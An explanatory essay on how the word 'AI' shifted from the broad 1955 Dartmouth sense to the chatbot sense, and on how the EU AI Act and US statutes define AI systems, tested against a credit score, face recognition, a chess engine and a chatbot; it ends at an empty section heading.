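# How the shifting meaning of the word "AI" distorts safety and policy debates

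## What "AI" has meant since 1955

In the broad sense, "artificial intelligence" (AI) means a field of computer research that began in the United States in the mid-1950s, and the techniques and products that have come out of it. These include programs that follow hand-written rules, programs that search through possible moves or routes, statistical formulas, and systems that learn from examples. Since late 2022 a second sense, the chatbot sense, has spread in everyday speech, in which "AI" means ChatGPT, its rivals, and other tools that produce text or pictures on request.

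People still use both senses, often in the same conversation. Laws, contracts and official surveys frequently use the broad one, while many of their readers have the other in mind. A word's referent is the thing a person has in mind when using or hearing it, and two people can disagree at length about "AI" when they differ only in the referent.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, led the group, which included Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of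 intelligence so exactly that a machine can simulate it. It listed seven topics under the new heading. Two concerned computing in general: how to write programs that make full use of a machine and how to measure the size of a calculation. Four more ambitious topics were getting a computer to use language, form abstractions, improve itself and be creative through controlled randomness. The remaining topic was "neuron nets", networks of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells.

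Language and neuron nets together come close to describing a chatbot of 2026. So the label "AI" does cover chatbots, but using it to mean only chatbots takes one part for the whole.

The proposal also contained a working definition, which the National Academy of Sciences memoir *John McCarthy* (2024) quotes. The task was to get machines to do things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. This definition doesn't specify a technique, so any method qualifies if the behaviour is impressive enough, and what impresses people in a machine changes with time.

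McCarthy later gave two reasons for choosing the name. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled editing a collection of papers with Shannon, who wanted a modest title, so they called it *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and when he named the workshop he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had also wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, whose leading figure was Norbert Wiener. McCarthy thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He saw the digital computer as a tool for solving certain classes of problems, and he placed the new field in computer science rather than psychology.

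This history has produced two readings of the name. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) treats it as primarily branding, a way to pitch the workshop to funders and to stand apart from Wiener. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues similarly in *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that researchers at a few elite institutions used the brand to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. He does not mean this as an insult, and notes in a set of lecture slides that all disciplines are in a sense brands. On the scientific reading, the name marked a real difference of aim and method between programming digital computers to do things that take intelligence and building self-correcting machines.

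The two readings are easier to combine than their supporters suggest, since a name can advertise a programme and still pick one out. But the part of the branding story about funders looks weak. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist who went looking for something nefarious in the name's origin, reports in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (2025) that he found only conventional academic marketing and the marking of territory, without even a clever piece of grant writing. McCarthy's recollections, which he wrote down decades later without checking documents, point the same way. The audience he worried about was other researchers, and which papers they would send him. (If the name was bait for the foundation, it worked only moderately well. By McCarthy's account they asked for $15,000 and got $7,500.)

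His colleagues did not adopt the term immediately either. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought one of the few working programs to the workshop, kept using "complex information processing" for some years.

### The AI effect

The label "AI" depends on what looks intelligent, so its meaning shifts as machines improve. Once a program performs a task reliably, people tend to stop seeing the task as a sign of intelligence, and then stop calling the program AI. This is known as the AI effect. The best-known description of it comes from Larry Tesler of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, who said that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook included this shift in its definition of AI, as the study of how to get computers to do things that people do better for the moment.

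Chess is the standard example. The first chess programs could barely finish a game, and programs on a phone now beat grandmasters. Haigh remarks that instead of conceding that computers are cleverer than we are, we have agreed that chess does not need intelligence. The same happened with reading printed text and transcribing speech. The people who move the boundary have some justification, because if a machine can win at chess by sheer quantity of search, perhaps chess never required what we thought it did. The historian Stephanie Dick (2019) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that McCarthy himself was disappointed by IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it played by brute force and not in a human way.

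The boundary also depends on who did the work. In 1968 a team programming a robot named Shakey published A*, a method for finding the shortest route, and its members became prominent in AI. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had earlier published a closely related method that had no connection to AI. A lawmaker who wants to define AI by listing techniques has to decide how to classify such pairs, and there is no principle in the history for doing so.

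### Winters and other names

By the usual count, there have been two AI winters, 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when the field lost much of its funding and reputation after failing to deliver what its leaders had promised. Haigh disputes the first in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s. Membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978.

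Few people dispute the second AI winter. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, but the market collapsed at the end of the decade. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to *Between the Booms*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM. Many people kept doing the same work under other names. Software firms sold rule-based automation as "business logic". Researchers wrote "informatics", "analytics" or "knowledge-based systems" on their grant applications, partly because they saw their work as separate from AI and partly because the term "AI" put funders off.

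Machine learning, which fits a program's behaviour to data instead of having people write its rules, has not always been called AI. From the 1970s, a group at IBM built speech recognition this way, using counts from a very large body of text to predict which word was likely to come next. IBM did not think of this work as AI, although the Pentagon's research agency had filed its own speech programme under AI. The models behind today's chatbots also predict the next word from masses of text, using far more powerful methods, so they descend partly from work that was not labelled AI.

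Neural networks, the descendants of the 1955 neuron nets, also stopped being called AI. By the 1980s they had vanished from AI textbooks, and when they revived, their specialists preferred to call their work machine learning or, for networks with many layers, deep learning. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested.

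The following year AlexNet, a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto, easily won a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Investment poured into machine learning, and the name "AI" came back with it during the 2010s. Dick observed in 2019 that many machine learning theorists would not place their work in AI in the traditional sense, while companies and public-facing institutions billed it as AI. Artzi likewise says the label came from outside the field, through funding initiatives and publicity. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* that the name's appeal was cultural, because "machine learning" sounds technical while everyone has seen artificial intelligence at the cinema. He adds that reviving an old name for a new technology was unusual in the computer industry, which normally invents new names for old things.

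Most AI of the 1960s to the 1980s manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and today's systems resemble it "in name only", as Dick puts it. The machine learning researcher Michael Jordan went further in a 2018 passage quoted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*. He argued that Wiener's agenda of statistics, pattern recognition and control has come to dominate under the name "AI", which McCarthy chose to distance his work from Wiener's.

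### The narrowing after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. LLMs are one kind of generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code. A spam filter is not generative AI because it only sorts existing messages.

Observers agree that "AI" is now used mainly to mean generative systems, especially chatbots. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that the release made conversation the standard form of AI in the public imagination, although much of the technology had long been used in specialised systems with no chat window, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Luccioni and LaCroix find that public discussion and financial markets now largely equate AI with LLMs and chatbots.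 At Haigh's university, anybody who mentions artificial intelligence is almost certainly talking about the generative kind. Haigh recalls that only a few years earlier, Wooldridge had published a book complaining that the scripted chatbots then found on websites "are not AI".

These are impressions, if well-informed ones. The measurements are fewer, and most of them measure something next door to the question.

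The best comes from *DHPLT* (2026), a collection of web text in many languages, sorted by period. Its makers trained a separate model on each period, which assigns every word a vector (a list of numbers) according to the words that tend to appear around it. Words that turn up in similar company get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

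cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. In the period 2011–2015 the nearest neighbours of the English "AI" included "multiplayer", "NPCs" (the characters in a video game that no player controls), "animations" and "FPS". In the middle period they included "chatbots", "IoT" for the internet of things, and "RPA", a kind of software that takes over office routines. In the latest they included "generative", "ChatGPT" and "LLMs". Spanish and Russian moved in the same direction. The Spanish abbreviation went from neighbours like "algoritmos" to "generativa" and "ChatGPT", and the Russian one from robots and blockchain to neural networks and ChatGPT.

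This is evidence of a shift, though not quite the one people usually describe. In web text from the early 2010s, "AI" to a good extent meant the software that controls enemies in shooting games, a far narrower sense than anything McCarthy proposed. The general public may never have held the broad sense, and may only have swapped one familiar product for another. The presence of "chatbots" in the middle list suggests that this swap was under way before the current products took over. However, the method gives each word a single vector, an average over all its uses, so the result cannot show what share of writers mean a chatbot. Writers who specify "generative AI" also bring the vectors for "generative" and "AI" closer together, even though the qualifier preserves the broad sense of "AI".

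*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to label news sentences that mention AI, marking the kind of situation each one described and who played which part in it. This produced 420,155 labels. After ChatGPT's release, AI, and especially ChatGPT, appeared as the speaker much more often. This could mean that journalists had begun to picture AI as something that talks, or only that they had written many stories about ChatGPT while "AI" kept its old range of meanings.

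Twitter data are harder to interpret. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) lists the words most typical of tweets about AI before the release ("data", "technology", "datascience", "machine", "bigdata") and after it ("openai", "memecoins", "gpt", "gem", "binance"), leaving out the names of generative tools. Three of the five later words come from cryptocurrency promotion, so the list reflects who was tweeting as much as what they meant. The study also shows Google searches for AI rising, but search counts measure attention rather than meaning. A larger study, *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), analyses 3.8 million tweets from 117 countries reacting to ChatGPT's launch. It argues that ChatGPT made tangible a technology that most people had known only in the abstract. That is a plausible cause of the narrowing, but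 the study can't measure the narrowing itself because its tweets were selected for being about ChatGPT.

A direct test would ask comparable groups of people, before and after 2022, to describe AI in their own words. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) surveyed people in eight countries before that date, asking for an unprompted description of AI and examples of its use. None of the corpus studies above provides a comparable survey from after 2022. The measured evidence is therefore thin. It is consistent in direction but doesn't show how many people now mean a chatbot when they say "AI".

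Meanwhile, sellers have been stretching the word. In *Rethinking intelligence*, Correia (2026) notes that companies label everything from spam filters to photo editors "AI-powered", and that "AI" has also become almost synonymous with tools such as ChatGPT. People want a short name for the tools they use every day, while companies want the prestige of the name for whatever they already sell. Luccioni and LaCroix go further, arguing that technology companies profit from the confusion itself; Correia would rather replace the term. The marketing reverses the AI effect. Spam filters had become too ordinary to count as AI, but companies now sell them as AI again, and customers who see the label may well imagine something like ChatGPT reading their mail.

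### Four test systems

Four ordinary systems, all of which somebody calls AI, make a convenient test for any definition.

The first is a credit score. A lender takes the records of past borrowers and fits a formula to them by logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The formula adds up facts about an applicant, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the total z into a probability of default:

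p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the facts and the b's are the weights, which a computer chooses to make the recorded defaults and repayments as probable as possible. Suppose the result is z = −3 + 0.5 × (missed payments) + 2 × (share of credit limit used). Someone who has missed two payments and used half their limit has z = −1, which means a 27% chance of default. The lender then converts this into points. Anyone could check the arithmetic on a pocket calculator. This is machine learning because the weights come from data, but statisticians developed the method for their own purposes, and many of them would be surprised to hear it called AI.

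The face-recognition classifier also learns from data, but it uses a neural network with millions of adjustable weights. The network turns a photograph of a face into a vector. Its makers train it on many pictures until photographs of the same person give similar vectors and photographs of different people do not. To identify a stranger, the system compares the new vector with those on file and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold that a person has set. Like the credit score, it is a narrow classifier, meaning a system trained for one task that outputs a label or a score.

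The third system, a chess engine of the old kind, learns nothing. It looks ahead through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It then values each final position by a formula that a programmer wrote, say nine points for a queen and five for a rook with something added for a safe king, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always answers well. (The strongest engines today use a learned formula at this last step. The test engine does not.)

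The last is a chatbot built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time. Developers train an LLM to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The chatbot is a product that adds a chat window to that model, and often tools for searching the web or running code. The distinction between model and product matters in law. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform many distinct tasks, whatever product it ends up in. Legislators often single out frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

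Another legal term, "automated decision system," means software whose output makes or shapes decisions about people, whatever technique it uses.

| | Credit score | Face recognition | Chess engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (broad sense) | Yes, though some statisticians would object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine learning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Narrow classifier | Yes | Yes | No | No |
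| Automated decision system | Yes | If someone acts on the match | No | If someone uses it to decide about a person |
| Generative AI | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI (chatbot sense) | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the broad sense of "AI" covers all four systems. The chatbot sense covers just one, and it excludes the two most likely to lead to someone being denied a loan or arrested.

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses and works only if nobody notices. For example, someone might argue that banks have used AI to judge loan applications for decades, that AI makes up court cases, and that banks have therefore for decades trusted loan decisions to something that makes things up. Both premises are true, but the first is about credit-scoring models and the second is about chatbots. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a logistic regression used for credit scoring can't invent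 a court case.

A legal definition can be too broad for its purpose (over-inclusive) or too narrow (under-inclusive). A rule meant to stop chatbots from giving children dangerous advice would also put duties on the maker of a chess engine if it covered "any software that performs a task requiring human intelligence". A rule meant to protect borrowers from unfair automated refusals would miss credit scoring if it covered only "generative AI".

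## The European Union's AI Act: a definition rewritten as chatbots arrived

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, while most governments had settled for ethics guidelines and recommendations. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, where national ministers sit, and the elected Parliament then negotiated changes. ChatGPT came out roughly halfway between the proposal and the Act's entry into force in August 2024.

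Most of the Act applies only to "AI systems", so a company whose software falls outside that definition can ignore nearly all of it. Lawmakers rewrote the definition at every stage. Chatbots had less influence on these changes than the dates suggest, though they did much to shape a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

### From a list of techniques to "inference"

The final wording comes from a definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets common standards. In May 2019 its members adopted principles on AI, which described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. This definition doesn't specify a technique, so it covers even the old chess engine, whose objective is to win and whose output is a move.

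The Commission's original 2021 draft defined an AI system as software made with at least one technique listed in Annex I. The Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) presents that draft alongside comments from Hungary, Ireland and France. The annex covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and a third group made up of statistics, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. All four test systems qualified: the credit score as statistics, the chess engine as search, and the face-recognition classifier and the chatbot as machine learning. So did a lot of ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet that predicts sales by fitting a trend line to last year's figures.

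The Commission paired this broad definition with a short list of regulated uses, an approach that Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called hybrid. The Council of the EU still thought the definition too wide. To separate AI from "more classical software systems", its negotiating text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based approaches but dropped the group that began with statistics. The Council also deleted the annex and the Commission's power to add to it. The employers' federation BusinessEurope welcomed the narrower definition.

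This change made it unclear for the first time whether the credit score counted as AI. The annex covered logistic regression as a statistical method, so nobody had to decide whether it was also machine learning. Under the Council's text, the credit score's status depended on that decision.

Parliament voted for its own version in June 2023 by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This version removed techniques from the definition and brought the wording closer to the OECD's. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, the European Parliament (2023) proposed distinguishing AI from simpler software by its capacity for learning, reasoning or modelling. But it added that comparatively simple methods, such as Bayesian estimation and decision trees, might also leave legal gaps for the Act to fill.

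In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition, partly so that the EU and Japan could align with it. Article 3(1) of the final Act follows the revision closely.

| Text | Technique or inference | Autonomy | Adaptiveness | Outputs, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | None named | Varying levels | Absent | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| Commission draft, 2021 | Software made with a technique from Annex I | Absent | Absent | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions |
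| Council of the EU, 2022 | Infers, by machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | "Elements" of autonomy | Absent | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| European Parliament, 2023 | None named | Varying levels | Absent | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, revised 2023 | Infers from input | Varying levels | Varying levels | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
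| AI Act, 2024 | Infers from input | Varying levels | "May exhibit" it | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |

Almost every system meets the autonomy condition in practice, though it looks demanding. The Council of the EU paid close attention to the wording, replacing "a certain level" with "elements" in one draft, but the Commission reads the condition as excluding only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that works out an applicant's score by itself is autonomous enough, even if a clerk types in the applicant's details.

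The OECD added adaptiveness to describe systems that keep changing after release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user. The Act's drafters wrote that a system "may" be adaptive, so the criterion doesn't exclude systems that never change.

The OECD made another change, clearly with chatbots in mind. Its 2019 text, like the Commission's draft, referred to objectives defined by humans, but the revised text allows objectives to be "explicit or implicit". The OECD gives ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives, because nobody programmed them directly. It acquired them partly by imitating human writing and partly from training on people's feedback. Under the older wording, a chatbot's maker could have argued, though weakly, that the law did not cover its product.

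The remaining criterion, inference, excludes nearly all the systems that fall outside the definition, and the word has two meanings here. For the OECD, a system infers when it passes an input through a model to compute an output, as when a neural network processes the pixels of a photograph. A credit-scoring formula also infers in this sense, since it turns facts about an applicant into a probability. Recital 12 of the Act is stricter. It excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and it ties inference to the techniques used to build the system, namely the Council's two groups from 2022, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Lawmakers had removed the list of techniques from the definition, then put most of it back in the recital that explains the definition.

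### Where "content" came from

The AI Act's draft definition already listed "content" among the outputs of AI systems before ChatGPT was released. The OECD added the word to its own definition in 2023 to make clear that its principles cover generative AI.

The European Commission listed "content" first among the outputs in its definition of AI in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT did not prompt its inclusion. The Council's text, dated five days before the release, explained the word in brackets as "generative AI systems". Parliament then removed it, during the excitement about chatbots, on the ground that content is a form of prediction. The word returned when the EU adopted the OECD's wording, which is why it is now second in the list.

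Parliament had a point, because a large language model works by prediction and a definition that mentions only predictions already covers it. The OECD agrees that content is technically a subset of the other outputs. Including the word "content" prevented a possible quibble, but it is hard to name a system that the Act covers only because of that word.

### Why general-purpose models got their own chapter

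Chatbots caused more difficulty for the rest of the law. The 2021 draft attached duties mainly to a system's purpose. Hiring was on the list of sensitive uses, so a program for sorting job applicants was "high-risk" and its maker had to test and document it. A large language model has no such purpose. One customer may use it to sort job applicants and another to write birthday poems, and the developer may never know how it is used.

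The Council had noticed this before ChatGPT. Its 2022 text added a title on general-purpose AI systems that would have required them to meet some of the high-risk requirements, with the details to be set after a consultation and an impact assessment. In 2023, Parliament preferred immediate duties for what it called foundation models. The final Act has a separate Chapter V for general-purpose AI models, which it defines by the range of tasks they can perform.

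The chapter concerns models, whereas Article 3(1) defines systems. Under the Act's recitals, a model is a component that becomes part of an AI system once other components, such as a user interface, are added. Lawmakers regulated models as a separate category, so they could cover a company that only sells access to a model without broadening the definition of "AI system". Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

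Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also run evaluations (including adversarial tests), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, lawmakers added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

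A standard approximation for language models shows where the line falls. If N is the number of weights in the model and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training, the total is about

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weight. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the 10^25 threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it. Later training to improve the model adds to the total.

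A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law. It needs these powers because computation is only a proxy for ability. Better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Still, engineers working from the same training records should get about the same total, which makes the threshold easier to apply consistently than the definition in Article 3(1). American states later wrote similar thresholds into their frontier-model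 laws, at a higher figure.

### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and four days later the European Commission gave those lawyers some help by approving draft guidance on it, which it formally adopted in July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are the fullest account of what the Commission thinks the definition means, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

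Much of the account is uncontroversial. Spam filters trained on labelled emails, image classifiers, fraud detectors, language models and the early expert systems for medical diagnosis all count as AI systems. The problems are in the exclusions, which fall into four groups.

The clearest case the Commission excludes from the Act's definition of AI is basic data processing, where software follows fixed instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database query for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet and a dashboard of sales figures. The Commission also excludes simple prediction systems, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, because a basic statistical rule can match their performance. It concedes that such programs may technically count as machine learning.

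The Commission also excludes classical heuristics from the definition, meaning rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. Its example is a chess program that works just like the test engine.

The Commission's remaining exclusion covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Its examples are a weather model that uses machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds, and a satellite network that uses it to allocate bandwidth. This exclusion is the odd one because the Commission accepts that such systems infer. It excludes them because they don't go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of use as one sign of this.

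These reasons are hard to reconcile. If basic data processing involves no learning at any stage, a machine learning model that approximates clouds doesn't qualify. The test of long use is stranger still, because it makes the AI effect part of official guidance, so that a method stops being AI once it becomes familiar. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and the Commission surely doesn't mean to exclude them.

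### The four test systems

| | Article 3(1) and recital 12 | Commission guidelines | Consequence under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Probably an AI system | Unclear | High-risk if it is an AI system, nothing if it is not |
| Face recognition | AI system | AI system | Depends on use: banned, high-risk or neither |
| Chess engine | Unclear | Not an AI system | No duties specific to chess either way |
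| Chatbot | AI system | AI system | Transparency duties, with Chapter V for the model |

The chatbot and the face-recognition classifier are easy to classify as AI under the Act, because both learn from data and the Commission mentions systems like them by name. Their makers' obligations depend on how the systems are used. Police may not use face recognition to identify people in public in real time, apart from listed exceptions, and identifying strangers from a distance is otherwise high-risk. A phone that checks its owner's face before unlocking is neither prohibited nor high-risk, although it may contain much the same network.

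The Commission's guidelines exclude the chess engine from the definition of AI because it does not learn from data. Very little depends on whether the engine counts as AI, but the reason is weak. Expert systems do not learn from data either, and the Commission counts them as AI because they work from knowledge that people have encoded. A programmer who decides that a queen is worth nine points has also encoded knowledge, and the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

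A credit score's weights come from data, so it appears to satisfy recital 12, but whether it counts as AI also depends on how the Commission's guidelines are read. They may exclude only tools that accelerate or approximate regression, as the weather and satellite examples suggest, or they may exclude regression itself, as an established method that doesn't go beyond basic data processing. The narrower exclusion fits the rest of the document better, because the Commission treats spam filters and fraud detectors as AI regardless of their formula, and both can run on exactly the same formula as a credit score. But a lender's lawyer could plausibly defend the wider exclusion, and would have a motive to, because assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

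### Too broad, too narrow, and whether it matters

Critics call the definition both too broad and too narrow. The text has to be clear enough for companies to rely on and flexible enough to cover techniques that don't yet exist. The law firm CMS, in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, thinks these aims conflict, and that lawmakers therefore committed themselves only to "the absolute minimum". The definition covers any formula with an input and an output if "inference" means what the OECD describes. But the guidelines exclude regression, and if they are right to do so, the definition misses a technique that can be used to decide whether someone gets a loan.

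The law firm Linklaters raises a more basic objection in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*. It finds that the guidelines leave plenty of grey area and asks how well that area matches the harms the law is meant to address. The technique a system uses is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since a biased formula with six weights can reject the same loan applicants as a biased neural network with six million.

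Linklaters also gives the best reply, that the Act is "inch wide; mile deep". The heavy duties apply to only a few uses, and the technology needed for those uses will often be AI on any reading of the definition. For other uses, whether a system counts as AI is largely academic. The European Commission likewise points out that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. On this view, the definition is only a first test, and the list of uses mainly determines which systems face obligations.

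This reply seems right for most software. It explains why the chess engine is no cause for concern, and why a definition that would be far too broad in a law regulating every AI system may be tolerable here. But it overlooks two things. Until 2026, Article 4 required everyone who supplied or used an AI system at work to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", whatever the system did, so meeting the definition was enough to create a small obligation. The reply also assumes that sensitive uses need sophisticated technology, but credit scoring doesn't. Listing a use as high-risk doesn't protect a borrower if the lender's method falls outside the definition of an AI system.

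One can defend leaving simple formulas out. The high-risk rules are meant to address problems such as unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and a logistic regression is easy to check. EU data protection law also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, whatever technique it uses. But bias is also one of the problems the high-risk rules are meant to address, and a formula that is easy to check can still be unfair. It would have been simpler to regulate all credit scoring, regardless of technique.

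The word "AI" does damage in the Act because the law applies only to systems that count as AI. The EU therefore needed a boundary between AI and other software, and the field has never had one that tracks harm. Chatbots did not confuse the Commission, the Council or Parliament, which all knew that they were regulating more than generative tools.

### The amendments of 2026

The first substantive amendments to the Act leave that boundary unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It amends parts of Article 3 but not Article 3(1). It adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies and narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide when AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. A part that only improves convenience or performance no longer fulfils a safety function,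 but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The recitals mention no change to the definition of a general-purpose model or to the 10^25 threshold.

The delays matter more for the test systems. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment among the listed uses. A private lender whose scoring system is already in service by December 2027 will have to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. The argument about logistic regression may therefore not reach a court for years.

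Lawmakers also softened the literacy duty. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The definition had placed only a small burden on the makers and users of harmless systems, and this change removes much of it.

By contrast, since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material. For general-purpose tools, the ban on supply applies where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Makers of generative systems already on the market before August had until the same day to start marking their output as artificial. Lawmakers wrote both rules by describing the output that worried them, without redefining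 AI.

The amendments bring back a list of techniques. A new Annex XIV sorts AI systems into categories so that the bodies that certify high-risk products can state which kinds they are competent to examine. One category covers symbolic AI, expert systems and systems "based on search and optimisation". Another covers machine learning "excluding generative AI". Generative AI has its own category, as do emerging technologies such as AI agents. The annex doesn't change the legal definition, but it lists search as an AI technique four years after the Council struck it from the old annex and one year after the Commission excluded the chess engine.

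## American statutes: a 2020 definition and the later frontier-model laws

The United States has no general AI law like the European Union's, but it has had a federal definition of AI since January 2021. Congress wrote it for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates AI research across federal agencies. The definition appears in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The act put no duties on software companies, so a loose definition did no harm. Presidents and legislators have since reused the definition for other purposes, while the newest state laws regulate either very large models or automated decisions about people.

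### What the definition covers

The first sentence follows the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly, as Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* shows. A system qualifies if it runs on a machine, works towards objectives people have defined, and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The second sentence describes AI systems as taking in data from machines and people to "perceive" their surroundings, turning those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and using the models to work out options.

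It is unclear whether the second sentence adds conditions or only describes typical systems. The answer doesn't matter for the credit score or the face-recognition classifier, since both are models that a computer has fitted to data.

The chess engine satisfies the first sentence, as it did the OECD's, because the board on the screen counts as a virtual environment. It may fail the second, because its formula for valuing positions didn't come from automated analysis. But the same chapter defines machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence", which suggests that Congress thought AI also included other kinds of programs, even ones that don't learn. That favours the looser reading, under which the engine is AI.

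### How it spread

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, adopted the 2020 act's definition of AI by cross-reference. It also defined two terms that the act doesn't mention. It defined generative AI as a class of AI models that produce synthetic content. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general model with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping an amateur to make a biological weapon.

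President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two administrations disagreed about most of AI policy, but Trump's own AI order later that month, which CustomsMobile reproduces, kept the definition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, also kept it.

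State legislators also borrowed the 2020 definition. A 2023 Michigan bill, described in MultiState's *What Is AI?*, used the definition's first sentence, and the original text of New York's frontier-model law used both sentences.

Copying one definition from law to law at least spares agencies from arguing over whether two orders cover the same systems. Mercatus Center's *What Is AI?* notes that hundreds of definitions of AI exist and welcomes Congress's decision to settle on one. But a shared definition is not necessarily suitable for every purpose. A law that fines people needs a more exact definition than a law that coordinates research.

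### Too narrow and too broad

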